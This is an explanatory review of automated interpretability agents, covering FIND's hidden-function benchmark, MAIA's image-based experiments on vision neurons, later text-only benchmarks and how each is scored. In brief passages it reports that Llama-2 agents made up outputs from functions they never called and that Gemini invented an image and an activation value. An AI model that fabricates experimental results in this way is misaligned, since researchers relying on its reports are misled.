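# Automated interpretability agents and the limits of text-only experiments

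## What an interpretability agent can do and see

An automated interpretability agent is a language model that studies another neural network, or part of one, by running experiments on it. The agent chooses an input, observes how this target responds, revises its hypothesis, and eventually writes an explanation in plain language. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first agent of this kind, which could only type inputs and read outputs. Later agents can request generated images, read individual numbers inside the target, overwrite those numbers, or query a tool that translates them into words.

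Interpretability is the study of what a trained network has learned and how it produces its outputs. Engineers design the training procedure, but they don't write the rules the network learns. Researchers long looked for those rules by hand, one component at a time, which quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model that is tiny by present standards, has 307,200 neurons.

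### Inside the target

When a language model processes the sentence "She parked the car outside the station", it splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recomputes the list at each layer. A neuron is a single unit that produces one activation at each token. Suppose one neuron's activation is large at "car", and at "bus" and "motorcycle" in other sentences, but near zero at "boat" and "love". A researcher might label it the road-transport neuron.

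Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that the same neuron may fire on cars and also on something unrelated to them. The leading hypothesis, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), is that models encode more concepts than they have dimensions, so concepts have to share neurons. A concept may then be represented by a direction, which is a fixed pattern across many activations. A feature is a direction that corresponds to a recognisable concept. If h is the list of activations at the token "car", the hypothesis is that h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a feature and each α its strength, and road transport is one of the features with a high α. Barez and colleagues also ask that pushing the activations along a feature's direction change the model's behaviour involving that concept.

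To find such directions, researchers train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder. It converts h into a much longer list z, almost all zeros, and then rebuilds h from z. Training minimises ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where D is the decoder, which rebuilds h. The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, and the λ term penalises having many nonzero entries in z at once. One entry might be active for cars and buses but zero for boats. The autoencoder produces thousands of these entries per layer, without labels for what they represent.

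An attention head moves information between tokens. In "The car broke down, so she left it there", for example, a head might move information about the car to the position of "it". A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one task, such as the heads and neurons that let the model finish "She could not drive to work because someone had stolen her" with "car".

### Labels from a fixed set of examples

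Researchers automated the labelling of neurons before they automated experiments on them. In one-shot labelling, a program gathered the inputs on which a neuron fired most strongly, called exemplars, and a model described what they had in common. The method involved no follow-up experiments.

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced a method of this sort, MILAN, for networks that process images. MILAN takes the fifteen images that activate a neuron most, marks the regions where it fires, and searches for the description d with the highest value of log p(d | E) − log p(d), where E is the set of regions. The first term measures how likely a person would be to describe those regions with d. The subtraction penalises phrases that people would use about almost any neuron. (In practice the method gives the subtracted term a weight of only 0.2, because the full penalty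 produces clumsy English.)

One neuron in that work fires on grass near animals but not on grass alone. Fifteen pictures of animals on grass fit the label "grass" as well as they fit "grass near animals". Distinguishing the two labels requires a picture of grass without animals, which will never be among the fifteen images that activate the neuron most. The paper acknowledges that these top-activating images do not completely characterise what a neuron does.

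*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) moved the approach to text, with GPT-2 XL as the target. The class notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describe the procedure. The team ran tens of thousands of text excerpts through GPT-2 XL and gave GPT-4 the twenty that activated a neuron most. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of the neuron. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations on evaluation text from the explanation alone. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. OpenAI reported in its summary that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, though more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8.

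Even high-scoring labels did badly under a stricter test. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, sampled 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. They had a language model write sentences containing things each label covers, then checked whether the neuron fired. The neurons fired 64 per cent of the time. One labelled "days of the week" responded to Wednesday but not to Thursday. The labels also covered only half of the strings on which the neurons fired.

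Huang and colleagues use a small calculation to explain how a bad label gets a good score. If a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "years 2000 and 2001", half of what the label predicts is false. But the score is based on ten excerpts, five top-activating and five random, and the error can show up only if one of the random five contains "2001". If a fraction p of excerpts in the corpus contain "2001", the chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or about 5p for small p. When one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the error goes undetected about 995 times in 1,000.

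A label drawn from a fixed set of examples is only a hypothesis, because the examples contain few cases that could contradict it. Even a label that fits can hide a problem. *DECODE* (2026) describes one feature that fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another that fired only on "state". Each label was faithful to its own feature, but when a participant compared the two, the first feature turned out to cover "sta" words except "state", which is not a natural concept. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models develop during training, says that an explanation checked only on the kind of data that produced it can create an illusion of understanding. An explanation should predict what happens on inputs chosen to disprove its rivals.

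OpenAI also acknowledged that these labels describe when a neuron fires but not what its firing does. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops might make the next word more likely to start with a capital letter, or it might add one to a running count of sentences.

### The loop

Bills and colleagues had already partly addressed the narrowness of the examples. They asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, measured the neuron's activations on them and had GPT-4 revise the explanation. The revised explanations scored higher. An interpretability agent's whole method is to test and revise explanations in this way.

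In one session from FIND, the agent, GPT-4, investigated a stand-in for the road-transport neuron. Schwettmann and colleagues instructed another language model, Vicuna-13B, to judge whether a word belonged with the concept "road transport". GPT-4 was not given the concept and received only a number, Vicuna's probability of answering yes.

GPT-4 first tested six ordinary words (cat, dog, fish, tree, car, house) without a hypothesis. "Car" scored 0.98, and no other word scored above 0.002. In a second batch, which included words for feelings and vehicles, "bicycle" scored 0.41 and "airplane" 0.001. GPT-4 then hypothesized that the function responds to transport and tested this with a third batch, in which "bus" scored 0.98, "train" 0.13 and "boat" 0.0004. These results ruled out transport in general, so GPT-4 narrowed the hypothesis to ground vehicles. It tested "helicopter" and "submarine",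 which both scored near zero, and "motorcycle", which scored 0.95. It then stopped and wrote that the function is selective for ground transportation vehicles.

The answer is nearly right, but trains run on the ground too, and the 0.13 for "train" was a hint that the concept was roads. The agent decides when to stop testing, and here it stopped too soon. One more batch that included "locomotive" and "lorry" might have settled the matter.

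An agent produces a history of pairs, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), followed by a description d, where each a is an action and each o is the resulting observation. The agent can choose each action based on all the earlier pairs. In one-shot labelling, someone else fixes the actions in advance and the model supplies only d.

Later agents run the same loop with a stricter procedure. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) reads the latest results, lists three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and proposes the next experiments with a reason for each. The run ends when the agent returns a final hypothesis and makes no further requests. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) requires twelve test inputs that should activate the feature if the hypothesis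 is true and twelve matched controls that should not. In one case, a one-shot label had described a feature as expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. After the loop, all the revised labels included the feature's response to informal French, which the original label had omitted.

### Actions and observations

The action space is everything the agent may do to the target in an experiment. For FIND's numeric functions, the instructions read, "All you can do is call f(x)". The observation channel is what the agent gets to read after it acts, which may be text, a number, an image or a table of activations. Widening the observation channel does not widen the action space. An agent that can only write sentences and read the neuron's activation could get the same results from both of the possible full-stop neurons described earlier, and choosing better sentences would not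 help it tell them apart.

To tell them apart, the agent has to change the model's internal activations. Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs, to see how its output changes. Activation patching means replacing a component's activation with its value from another input, to measure what the component contributes. In the earlier example, an agent could add the road-transport direction while the model continues "For her birthday he bought her a" and check whether words for vehicles become more likely. Or it could run the sentence about the parked car with one attention head's activation replaced by its value from a sentence about a boat.

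The table lists six levels of access. It includes MAIA, a 2024 agent for vision models. An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them.

| Grade | What the agent does | What it reads | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in, text out | Sends text | The target's reply | A function in Schwettmann and colleagues that turns a country into its capital |
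| Text in, one internal number out | Sends text | The activation of one neuron or feature | The default tests in Marin-Llobet and Ferrando |
| Generated images in | Orders new or edited pictures | Activations, and the image regions behind them | MAIA |
| Supplied exemplars | Starts from inputs that somebody else chose | The target's results on them | One of the settings in Schwettmann and colleagues |
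| Changes to activations | Steers or patches | The change in the target's output | Patching in Haklay and colleagues |
| A tool that answers questions about activations | Asks a question in words | An answer in words | Activation oracles |

An agent can have several of these kinds of access at once, so they are not successive levels. The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) both writes inputs to find out what activates a feature and intervenes on the feature to see how the output changes. Access can also change during an investigation. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), the agent's instructions forbid causal interventions during an initial observation stage.

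A text-only agent can act on the target only by sending it text, but it may still read the target's internal values. White-box access means access to activations or weights, and black-box access means access to inputs and outputs alone. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent, in its default form, is text-only with white-box access, because it never alters the target (steering is optional) but every result it reads is an activation. Barez and colleagues instead divide the field into agents that rely solely on behaviour and agents with tools for the internals. This division doesn't separate agents that only read internal values from agents that also change them.

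The criticism that text-only agents can do too little goes back to 2024, when the researchers who built MAIA wrote, in a review of earlier work, that the 2023 agent explored inputs purely through language and that this limited its action space. They were partly criticising their own work, since Atkinson and Feucht name Tamar Rott Shaham and Sarah Schwettmann as the leaders of MAIA, and the same two share first authorship of FIND. The criticism is plainly right for a vision model, because a typed word is not an image. If the target takes words, the agent can already reach every possible input by typing, but it can't see or change the target's internals.

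Schwettmann and colleagues, whose best agent failed to describe 48 per cent of FIND's functions adequately, pointed to a different cause, the narrowness of the agents' search. Their agents tended to start with simple words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids, even though the rules allowed GPT-4 to try "tarantula" at any time.

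## The first agent: describing hidden functions by typing inputs (FIND, 2023)

Researchers can test the label "road transport" for a real neuron on more sentences, but they can't look up the right label. Schwettmann and colleagues therefore built FIND (Function Interpretation and Description) from small programs they had written themselves, and hid the programs' rules from the agent. Because they knew the rules, they could measure their best agent's failure rate, which was 48 per cent. Their Automated Interpretability Agent is an off-the-shelf language model, such as GPT-4, with a single command that runs the program on inputs it chooses. It can try many inputs at once and then try more. It then has to describe the rule in words and, for some functions, in Python code.

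### The hidden functions

FIND contains 2,275 functions. One thousand take numbers and follow an ordinary formula, such as a straight line, a sine wave or a square root, with randomly chosen parameters. The team made many of these harder, to imitate the untidiness of real networks. Some functions add or multiply two simpler formulas, some return noisy outputs, and some are small neural networks trained to approximate a formula. Others have a corrupted region, where the formula stops applying and the outputs cluster around the function's average. For example, a function might return |x| everywhere except between 40 and 52, where it always returns roughly 64.

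Another thousand functions take strings of letters. They reverse a word, capitalise it, swap one letter for another, or advance the last letter by one place in the alphabet. Seventy per cent combine such steps. For example, advancing the last letter of "apple" and then reversing the result gives "flppa".

The remaining 275 functions use the language model Vicuna-13B as a stand-in for parts of a network. Two hundred are concept functions like the road-transport example. Their output is p₁/(p₀ + p₁), where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities Vicuna gives to yes and no. Sixty of these respond to either of two concepts, as polysemantic neurons do. The other 75 functions cover 25 factual relations, such as country to capital or gemstone to colour, each in one intact version and two corrupted ones. One corrupted version of the capitals function returns "undefined" for every country in South America.

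Vicuna is an imperfect stand-in. On average, it output 0.85 for words that people had associated with a concept and 0.08 for unrelated words. But related words averaged only 0.38 for "hiking", and unrelated words averaged 0.71 for "the relationship of an element to its class". Even a perfect investigator would struggle to recover that second concept from the outputs.

The right answer to each of these problems is a rule linking inputs to outputs, so FIND measures how well an agent uses text-only access. It can't measure what the agent loses by not seeing or changing a target's internals. Schwettmann and colleagues say the benchmark tests necessary but not sufficient abilities.

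### How the scoring works

For numeric functions, the team ran the agent's code g against the true function f on inputs from −128 to 128 and computed a normalised error:

E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²]

An error below 0.1 counts as success. The denominator makes the test lenient when a function's outputs are far from zero. For example, if f(x) = 20 + 3 sin x, code that always returns 20 misses the sine term entirely but still passes, with an error of about 4.5/404.5, or 0.011. The standard for string functions is much stricter because the agent's code has to reproduce the outputs exactly on ten test strings.

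FIND scores descriptions in words differently, using a three-way choice test. A second language model reads the agent's description and picks which of three examples fits it. One example comes from the function, and the other two come from other functions of the same type. If the description is "Greek mythology" and the options are "Athena", "skiing" and "GPU", the second model should choose "Athena". Each function gets ten rounds. Guessing would succeed a third of the time, so a score of 0.33 means the description was no help.

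The evaluator, a version of Vicuna that the team fine-tuned for this job, is reliable. Given correct descriptions, it chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time, and its scores for individual functions correlated at about 0.9 with those of human judges. The test's weakness is that the team drew the wrong options at random, so a vague description is usually enough to identify the right one. For example, "ground transportation vehicles" distinguishes "bus" from "Athena" and "GPU" as well as "road transport" does.

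### Two published sessions

In the road-transport session, GPT-4 was lucky that "car" was among its first six words. The other five scored near zero, so GPT-4 could not have used them to choose which words to try next.

The other published session has a numeric target:

f(x) = 5.2 − 4.5 tanh((2π/5.9)(x − 5.7))

The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. Here the minus sign flips it, so f stays at 9.7 for low inputs, drops steeply around x = 5.7, and stays at 0.7 for higher inputs.

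GPT-4 first tested −129, −128, 0, 128 and 129. The function returned 9.7 for the first three, to within rounding, and 0.7 for the last two. After six more values, GPT-4 placed the change between −50 and 50 and tested every whole number in that range. This was a good experiment because it located the drop almost exactly. The outputs were 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6, 1.23 at 7 and 0.76 at 8.

GPT-4 then reported that the function falls between −6 and 0 and equals 0.7 for all inputs above zero. This contradicts its own data, since its code returns 0.7 at x = 0, where the function had returned 9.7 in the first batch. More access would not have helped, because the agent had already collected the numbers it needed and misread them.

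The scoring also misses the mistake. The benchmark's formula gives GPT-4's code an error of about 0.04, well under the threshold, because the code is badly wrong over only about 12 of the 256 units in the range and the large outputs on the left inflate the denominator. A simple step from 9.7 to 0.7 could be 15 units out of place and still pass.

### The scores, and what supplied exemplars changed

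GPT-4 is several generations old, so its results are mainly of historical interest. FIND also tested it on the concept and relation functions with ten exemplar words per function, two related to the target and eight unrelated. In one condition, GPT-4 wrote its description from the outputs for those ten words alone, as in one-shot labelling. In another, it started from the same words and could then run its own experiments.

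| Functions | Scored by | Agent alone | Exemplars alone | Exemplars, then experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | Code | 0.33 | not tested | not tested |
| String | Code | 0.23 | not tested | not tested |
| String | Choice test | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| Concept | Choice test | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Relation | Choice test | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

GPT-4's performance on string functions depended heavily on the measure. It usually described a function well enough for the evaluator to recognise it, but it reproduced the function exactly less than a quarter of the time. The concept score of 0.56 is also weaker than it looks, because the evaluator would be right a third of the time by guessing. Suppose that GPT-4 described a share p of the concepts well enough for the evaluator to choose correctly every time, and that the evaluator guessed on the rest. Then p + (1 − p)/3 = 0.56,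 which makes p about 0.34.

Weaker models failed more basically. Llama-2 agents scored close to zero on code and often made up the outputs instead of running the function. In one session, a Llama-2 agent reported a value of 0.8 for "dog" from a function it had never called. (The concept was journalism.)

The team blamed too narrow a search mainly because exemplars raised GPT-4's score on concepts from 0.56 to 0.89. The exemplars didn't let GPT-4 do anything new, since it could have typed the same words itself. In *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, an article from the team's laboratory, MIT CSAIL, Rott Shaham attributes the missed details to insufficient sampling and describes the supplied inputs as a way to guide the search.

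The data fit the diagnosis, but they also weaken the case for agents. On concepts, GPT-4 scored 0.89 from the exemplars alone, and further experiments did not improve its score. Nearly every word scores close to zero on a concept function, so the hard part is finding the first word that doesn't. Someone who already has two such words can often name what they have in common without experimenting.

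The experiments did help on relations. Exemplars alone gave 0.74, the agent alone 0.78, and the combination 0.92. This is probably because a few examples can fit several rules, while most inputs of the right type return something informative. "France" to "Paris" fits both "capital" and "largest city", and the agent can separate the two by trying "Australia".

Another limitation of the 0.89 is that the exemplars came from lists written by people who already knew the concept. Nobody can write such a list for an unexplained neuron. The usual substitute is the inputs that activate the neuron most, but these are the narrow examples that agents were supposed to improve on.

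### How easily an agent misses a region

An agent that tests only a few inputs can miss a corrupted region. Suppose a numeric function is corrupted on an interval of length 12, and the agent tries 11 evenly spaced values from −128 to 128. The values are 25.6 apart, so an interval placed at random contains one of them with probability 12/25.6, or 0.47. The agent therefore sees nothing unusual about 53 per cent of the time.

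An agent can locate FIND's corrupted regions by testing more values. When the regions are bounded intervals, they are 5 to 20 units long, so 53 evenly spaced values, just under 5 units apart, would include at least one in each region. The agent could then find each edge by testing halfway between a value with a normal output and one with an abnormal output, and three such tests would place the edge to within one unit. GPT-4 was free to do this, and in the tanh session it tested 101 values with one command.

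However, an agent that misses the interval may still be scored as successful. Suppose f(x) = x except between 40 and 52, where the function returns its average, zero. Code that returns x everywhere has an error of about 0.019, which counts as a success.

Words have no such grid. Alphabetical order puts "tarantula" close to "tardy", and no other ordering guarantees that evenly spaced words will land in every concept. Sometimes a natural list helps, such as the list of continents. If the corrupted region is South America, an agent that tests five of the world's roughly 195 countries at random has about a 73 per cent chance of missing all 12 countries there, whereas testing one country from each continent would always expose the corruption. But in other relations the corrupted region is books written before 1900, or people whose names begin with T, and the agent has to think of the dividing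 line before it can test both sides.

GPT-4 almost never found the corrupted region of a relation, which Schwettmann and colleagues also attribute to limited sampling. Missing the region has little effect on the choice test score, because only two of the ten rounds come from it. GPT-4 scored slightly higher on the corrupted relations than on the intact ones.

### Similar tests of newer models

Researchers have since given newer models the same kind of problem with different targets. These models' scores can't be compared directly with FIND's, but they do show which of GPT-4's difficulties newer models still have.

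Programs were still hard for models in early 2025. In *CodeARC* (2025), agents had to reconstruct 1,114 hidden Python functions by calling them on inputs of their choice, and the best of 18 models, OpenAI's o3-mini, succeeded on 52.7 per cent. In *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 96 hidden systems, including ciphers, circuits and algorithms. OpenAI's o3 did best, with over 70 per cent accuracy on most of the easy systems and about 40 per cent on most of the hard ones.

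Yin and colleagues also tested whether models use earlier results to choose later inputs. On circuits and ciphers, they compared ordinary sessions with sessions in which the model had to choose all its inputs before seeing any results. The three models they tried, o3-mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about equally well in both, although an agent that learns from each result should do better in the ordinary sessions. In one circuit, o4-mini mostly switched on one input at a time, in order, with or without seeing the results, a method that reveals little about how the inputs combine.

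A later model also misread data, as GPT-4 had with the tanh curve. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, gave GPT-4o up to 100 randomly chosen examples of a hidden program, formal language or equation. GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten examples, while statistical inference programs given the same examples kept improving. The researchers inspected 20 failures on equations and classed 16 as "overlooking", meaning the model had neglected information it already had.

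GPT-4o improved when it could choose its own queries. But when Geng and colleagues gave those queries and their answers to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, the copy did worse than the model that chose them. The copy didn't receive the first model's running analysis, so the benefit may come from stating and checking hypotheses as well as from better data. FIND's concept scores don't show this advantage of agents.

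The closest later test to FIND's concept functions is the guessing game in *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026). A model was given three items from a hidden category and could propose further sets of three, getting a yes or no for each. The first three items always came from a narrower category within the hidden one. If the hidden category was "animal", for example, they might all be vertebrates. A model that guesses "vertebrate" and tests only more vertebrates will get a yes every time. Only a test outside its guess, such as three insects, can show that the guess is too narrow.

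GPT-5.2-Chat did best of the 12 models, finding the category in 75 per cent of games. Models that more often tested words that fit their current guess tended to succeed less often (a correlation of −0.78). In 92 per cent of the games it lost, GPT-5.2-Chat had at some point proposed a rule about the words themselves, such as their first letter or number of vowels.

Testing inputs outside the guess isn't always right, though. GPT-4's guess of ground vehicles was too broad, so the useful test was an input inside the guess, a locomotive. Bertolazzi and colleagues designed their games so that the first guess would usually be too narrow. An agent studying a real neuron doesn't know whether its guess is too broad or too narrow, so it needs to test inputs both inside and outside the guess.

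Instructions alone can change the habit. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had models look for hidden rules about three numbers, and prompted them to try opposites or to track two complementary rules at once. Among models that reason at length before answering, the average success rate rose from 42 to 56 per cent. The models could make the same tests as before, so the gain came entirely from choosing them differently.

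The most recent evidence comes from a much harder task than any in FIND, with far larger targets. *ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked six agents to rebuild 18 hidden computer circuits, some with hundreds of thousands of components, by sending signals to their input pins and reading the outputs. Each agent had six hours per attempt, and an attempt succeeded only if the rebuilt circuit passed every hidden test. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were well ahead of the rest, each succeeding in roughly 40 per cent of attempts. The success rate across all six agents was 15.7 per cent.

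The agents could have sent every signal used in the hidden tests. In one attempt at a networking circuit, Claude Opus 5.5 never tried the address 255.255.255.255, which means "everyone on this network" and which the original circuit treats as a special case. Opus had carefully tested addresses near the edge of the local network and corrected its design, but its rebuilt version failed 25 of the 169 tests because of this omission. In five other attempts at the same circuit, Opus passed every test.

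Hints about where to look can help here too, though less dependably than FIND's exemplars did. In one attempt at the networking circuit, GPT-6 Astra had labels for the pins. It tried 12 operation codes for one type of message and found an unusual reply. In another attempt, this time without labels, it never sent that type of message and failed two tests. Across all 18 circuits, however, the labels raised the average score by only 3.5 percentage points, which Gou and colleagues could not distinguish from zero.

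A more systematic way to choose inputs is to calculate which one would be most informative. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, had a language model write many programs that fit the examples so far. Their algorithm groups programs that behave alike on a sample of inputs and estimates a probability for each group. It then picks the input x whose answer should reduce the uncertainty most. Since each program gives one definite answer, the expected gain in bits is

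I(x) = −Σ p(y | x) log₂ p(y | x)

where the sum runs over the possible answers y.

For example, suppose there are four equally likely hypotheses about the road-transport function: any transport, ground transport, road transport, and cars only. All four predict a high value for "car", so testing it gives no information. Only the first predicts a high value for "boat", so testing that word gives 0.81 bits on average. The first two predict a high value for "train" and the other two don't, so "train" gives a full bit and is the best of the three words to test.

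On the CodeARC functions, this method beat the benchmark's own agent with most of the language models that Chan and Cotterell tried. The largest gain in accuracy was 22 percentage points, and in some cases the method needed about ten fewer examples. However, it can only choose between hypotheses the language model has already proposed. If every candidate program treats 255.255.255.255 like any other address, the calculation gives that input a value of zero bits, so the algorithm would not prioritize testing it.

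## An agent with image tools for vision models (MAIA, 2024)

An agent that studies a neuron in a vision model has to find or make pictures, which FIND's agent could not do. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, an agent that can do both. MAIA combines GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images as well as text, with a library of functions for experimenting on vision models.

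### How MAIA runs an experiment

MAIA writes a short Python program, uses the results to revise its list of hypotheses, and then writes the next program. The programs use two classes, which are bundles of related functions.

The System class contains the target. MAIA specifies a model, a layer and a neuron, then calls `system.neuron` on a list of images. For each image, it receives the neuron's highest activation and a copy of the image with everything darkened except the regions that activated the neuron.

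The Tools class supplies the images and helps MAIA interpret the results. One function searches the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, for the 15 pictures that activate the neuron most. MAIA often starts with these exemplars, which are the kind MILAN describes. A second function generates pictures from a prompt with Stable Diffusion v1.5. A third uses InstructPix2Pix to edit a generated picture according to a written instruction.

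MAIA can also ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V to describe an image or to summarise what several images have in common. The copy isn't given MAIA's hypotheses, so they can't influence its description. MAIA keeps results for later experiments in a log and loses anything it doesn't record there.

### Testing a neuron with and without a bowtie

In one session, MAIA tested a neuron on generated pictures of a bowtie on a pet and on a child, to see whether the wearer made a difference. Editing the pictures can show whether the bowtie itself matters. A program that runs both tests might look like this:

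```python
def run_experiment(system, tools):
    scenes = ["a cat in a bowtie", "a child in a bowtie"]
    changes = ["replace the bowtie with a plain shirt"] * 2
    pictures, titles = tools.edit_images(scenes, changes)
    values, maps = system.neuron(pictures)
    tools.log_experiment(values, maps, titles, "bowtie test")
```

The editing function returns each original followed by its edited version, so MAIA measures the neuron's activation on four pictures. Suppose the activations are 9 for the cat in a bowtie and 1 for the same cat in a plain shirt, then 8 and 1 for the child. The response then depends almost entirely on the bowtie and very little on who wears it. Two separate photographs of cats, one with a bowtie and one without, would be weaker evidence because they would also differ in pose, lighting and background.

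MAIA can also test combinations that no photograph contains. In another experiment it added antelope horns to a horse, which separates the horns from the animals that normally have them. MILAN could not distinguish "grass" from "grass near animals" using its fifteen images, but MAIA could generate a dog on grass and replace the dog with a bench.

### How well the labels predict activations

For real neurons, Shaham and colleagues scored labels by how well they predicted activations on new images. They sampled 100 neurons from each of three models: ResNet-152, which classifies photographs; DINO, which learned from unlabelled images; and CLIP's image encoder, which learned to match images with captions. MAIA and MILAN labelled all 300 neurons, and eight interpretability researchers labelled a quarter of them using MAIA's tools.

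For each label, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron strongly and seven for unrelated images. For "intricate masks", it might request a Venetian mask for the first set and a red bus for the second. The prompts for the labels from MAIA, MILAN and the human expert formed a pool of 42. For each label, another copy of GPT-4 then picked the seven prompts from the pool that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it least. The researchers made the images with DALL-E 3, a different image generator, and averaged the neuron's activations on each set. If a label is good, the average is high on the matching images and low on the unrelated ones.

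Pooling the prompts helps expose incomplete labels. Suppose a neuron responds to both trains and dogs, but MAIA's label mentions only trains. If another method's label mentions dogs, some of its dog pictures may end up in MAIA's unrelated set and raise the neuron's average response to that set. If no method's label mentions dogs, the pool contains no dog pictures and the omission does not affect the score.

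Shaham and colleagues also tested whether the labels helped people predict which images activate a neuron. Participants read a neuron's label and picked which of four sets of ImageNet photographs activated the neuron strongly, so chance accuracy was 25 per cent.

| Test | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152: average activation on matching pictures minus unrelated ones | 1.57 | 2.23 | 2.17 | 2.81 |
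| CLIP: average activation on matching pictures minus unrelated ones | 1.05 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 1.40 |
| ResNet-152: people's correct choices | 66% | not tested | 79% | 85% |
| CLIP: people's correct choices | 57% | not tested | 65% | 70% |
| DINO: people's correct choices | 48% | not tested | 67% | 81% |

MAIA's labels were better than MILAN's on all three models. Shaham and colleagues describe MAIA's labels as often on a par with the experts' labels. That is fair for the activation scores but overstates the results of the test with people, where the experts did better every time. The researchers drew the test's three wrong sets of photographs at random, so people could often pick the right set from a vague label, as in FIND's choice test.

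CLIP-Dissect is a stronger competitor than MILAN. It matches a neuron's top images to a ready-made vocabulary in one pass, with no experiments. On ResNet-152 and CLIP, its labels separated matching from unrelated pictures slightly better than MAIA's did. MAIA was far ahead only on DINO, where pictures matching its labels averaged 1.93, compared with 0.44 for CLIP-Dissect. These results give little reason to use an agent just to name neurons in ResNet-152 or CLIP.

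### Synthetic neurons with known answers

Shaham and colleagues also adapted FIND's idea of artificial targets to images. They built 85 synthetic neurons from a detector that searches an image for whatever a text description specifies, and used the detector's confidence as the activation. Some neurons respond to a single concept, such as stripes, some to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments, and some to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

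Human judges read the true label and two competing descriptions, then chose the better match. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73 per cent of the time, and to the human expert's 53 per cent of the time. The experts had labelled only about 21 of these neurons. With ten judges for each, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the second result is effectively a tie. (The paper gives a much narrower interval.)

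The synthetic neurons are easier to describe than many real ones because the detector handles only fairly simple concepts. It can't imitate a neuron that detects edges, for example, or one that responds to the wheel-and-spoke pattern common to flower petals and bicycle tyres.

### Do the tools limit the agent?

To find out which tools mattered, Shaham and colleagues restricted MAIA's library and had it relabel the neurons that experts had labelled. MAIA did worse without generated images, and also without the ImageNet exemplars. The exemplars give it a place to start, as FIND's supplied words did, and the generated images let it test what the exemplars suggest.

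Shaham and colleagues then replaced Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3, a better generator. The average activation on matching pictures rose from 3.56 to 4.64 on ResNet-152 and from 3.62 to 4.34 on CLIP, but fell from 1.98 to 1.88 on DINO. They concluded that MAIA is limited more by the quality of its tools than by its ability to use them.

DALL-E 3 also drew the pictures used for scoring, which confounds this experiment. An agent that experiments with DALL-E 3 may find descriptions that suit DALL-E 3's style without understanding the neuron any better. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) checked for this problem in a later labelling method. The method's scores fell when its image generator differed from the one used for scoring, but the two versions did equally well on a measure that involved no generated images.

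That doesn't rule out a real benefit for MAIA, because Zaigrajew and colleagues compared two capable generators, SDXL and FLUX, whereas Stable Diffusion v1.5 sometimes failed to draw what MAIA requested. A fair test would score both versions of MAIA on real photographs.

The choice of agent also mattered. Shaham and colleagues gave the same tools to LLaVA-Next and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and both did much worse than GPT-4V. They tended to caption the images instead of revising their hypotheses, and they copied sample experiments from the instructions. After a test with a dog standing on grass, Gemini made up both the image it described, a cat lying on grass, and the activation it reported, 14.21.

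A stronger model did not make MAIA fully dependable either. *Beyond Top Activations* reran it with GPT-4o, and on the first attempt it produced no description for about 10 neurons in a ResNet and 20 in another vision model. The models used to run MAIA are all several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence of what a current model could do with the same tools.

### Separating dogs from their backgrounds

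MAIA's most practical test involved a classifier that had learned to rely on the backgrounds of pictures. Shaham and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-18, on Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds. In the training pictures, each breed usually appears against a particular background, such as snow or jungle. The test pictures change the pairings, so a network that relies on backgrounds makes mistakes. ResNet-18 classified 73.1 per cent of the test pictures correctly.

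The researchers first narrowed the vision model's 512 final-layer neurons to 50 by fitting a classifier with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, λ‖w‖₁, which pushes most weights to zero. MAIA then investigated each of the 50, judged whether it responded to one breed regardless of context, and kept 22. The researchers fitted a new final classifier to those 22 neurons, still using the biased pictures.

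| Neurons used | How they were chosen | Data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | The original network | Biased | 0.731 |
| 50 | Penalty on weights | Biased | 0.779 |
| 22 | Penalty on weights | Biased | 0.757 |
| 23 | MILAN's labels, sorted by hand | Biased | 0.786 |
| 22 | MAIA's experiments | Biased | 0.837 |
| 22 | Penalty on weights | Balanced | 0.865 |

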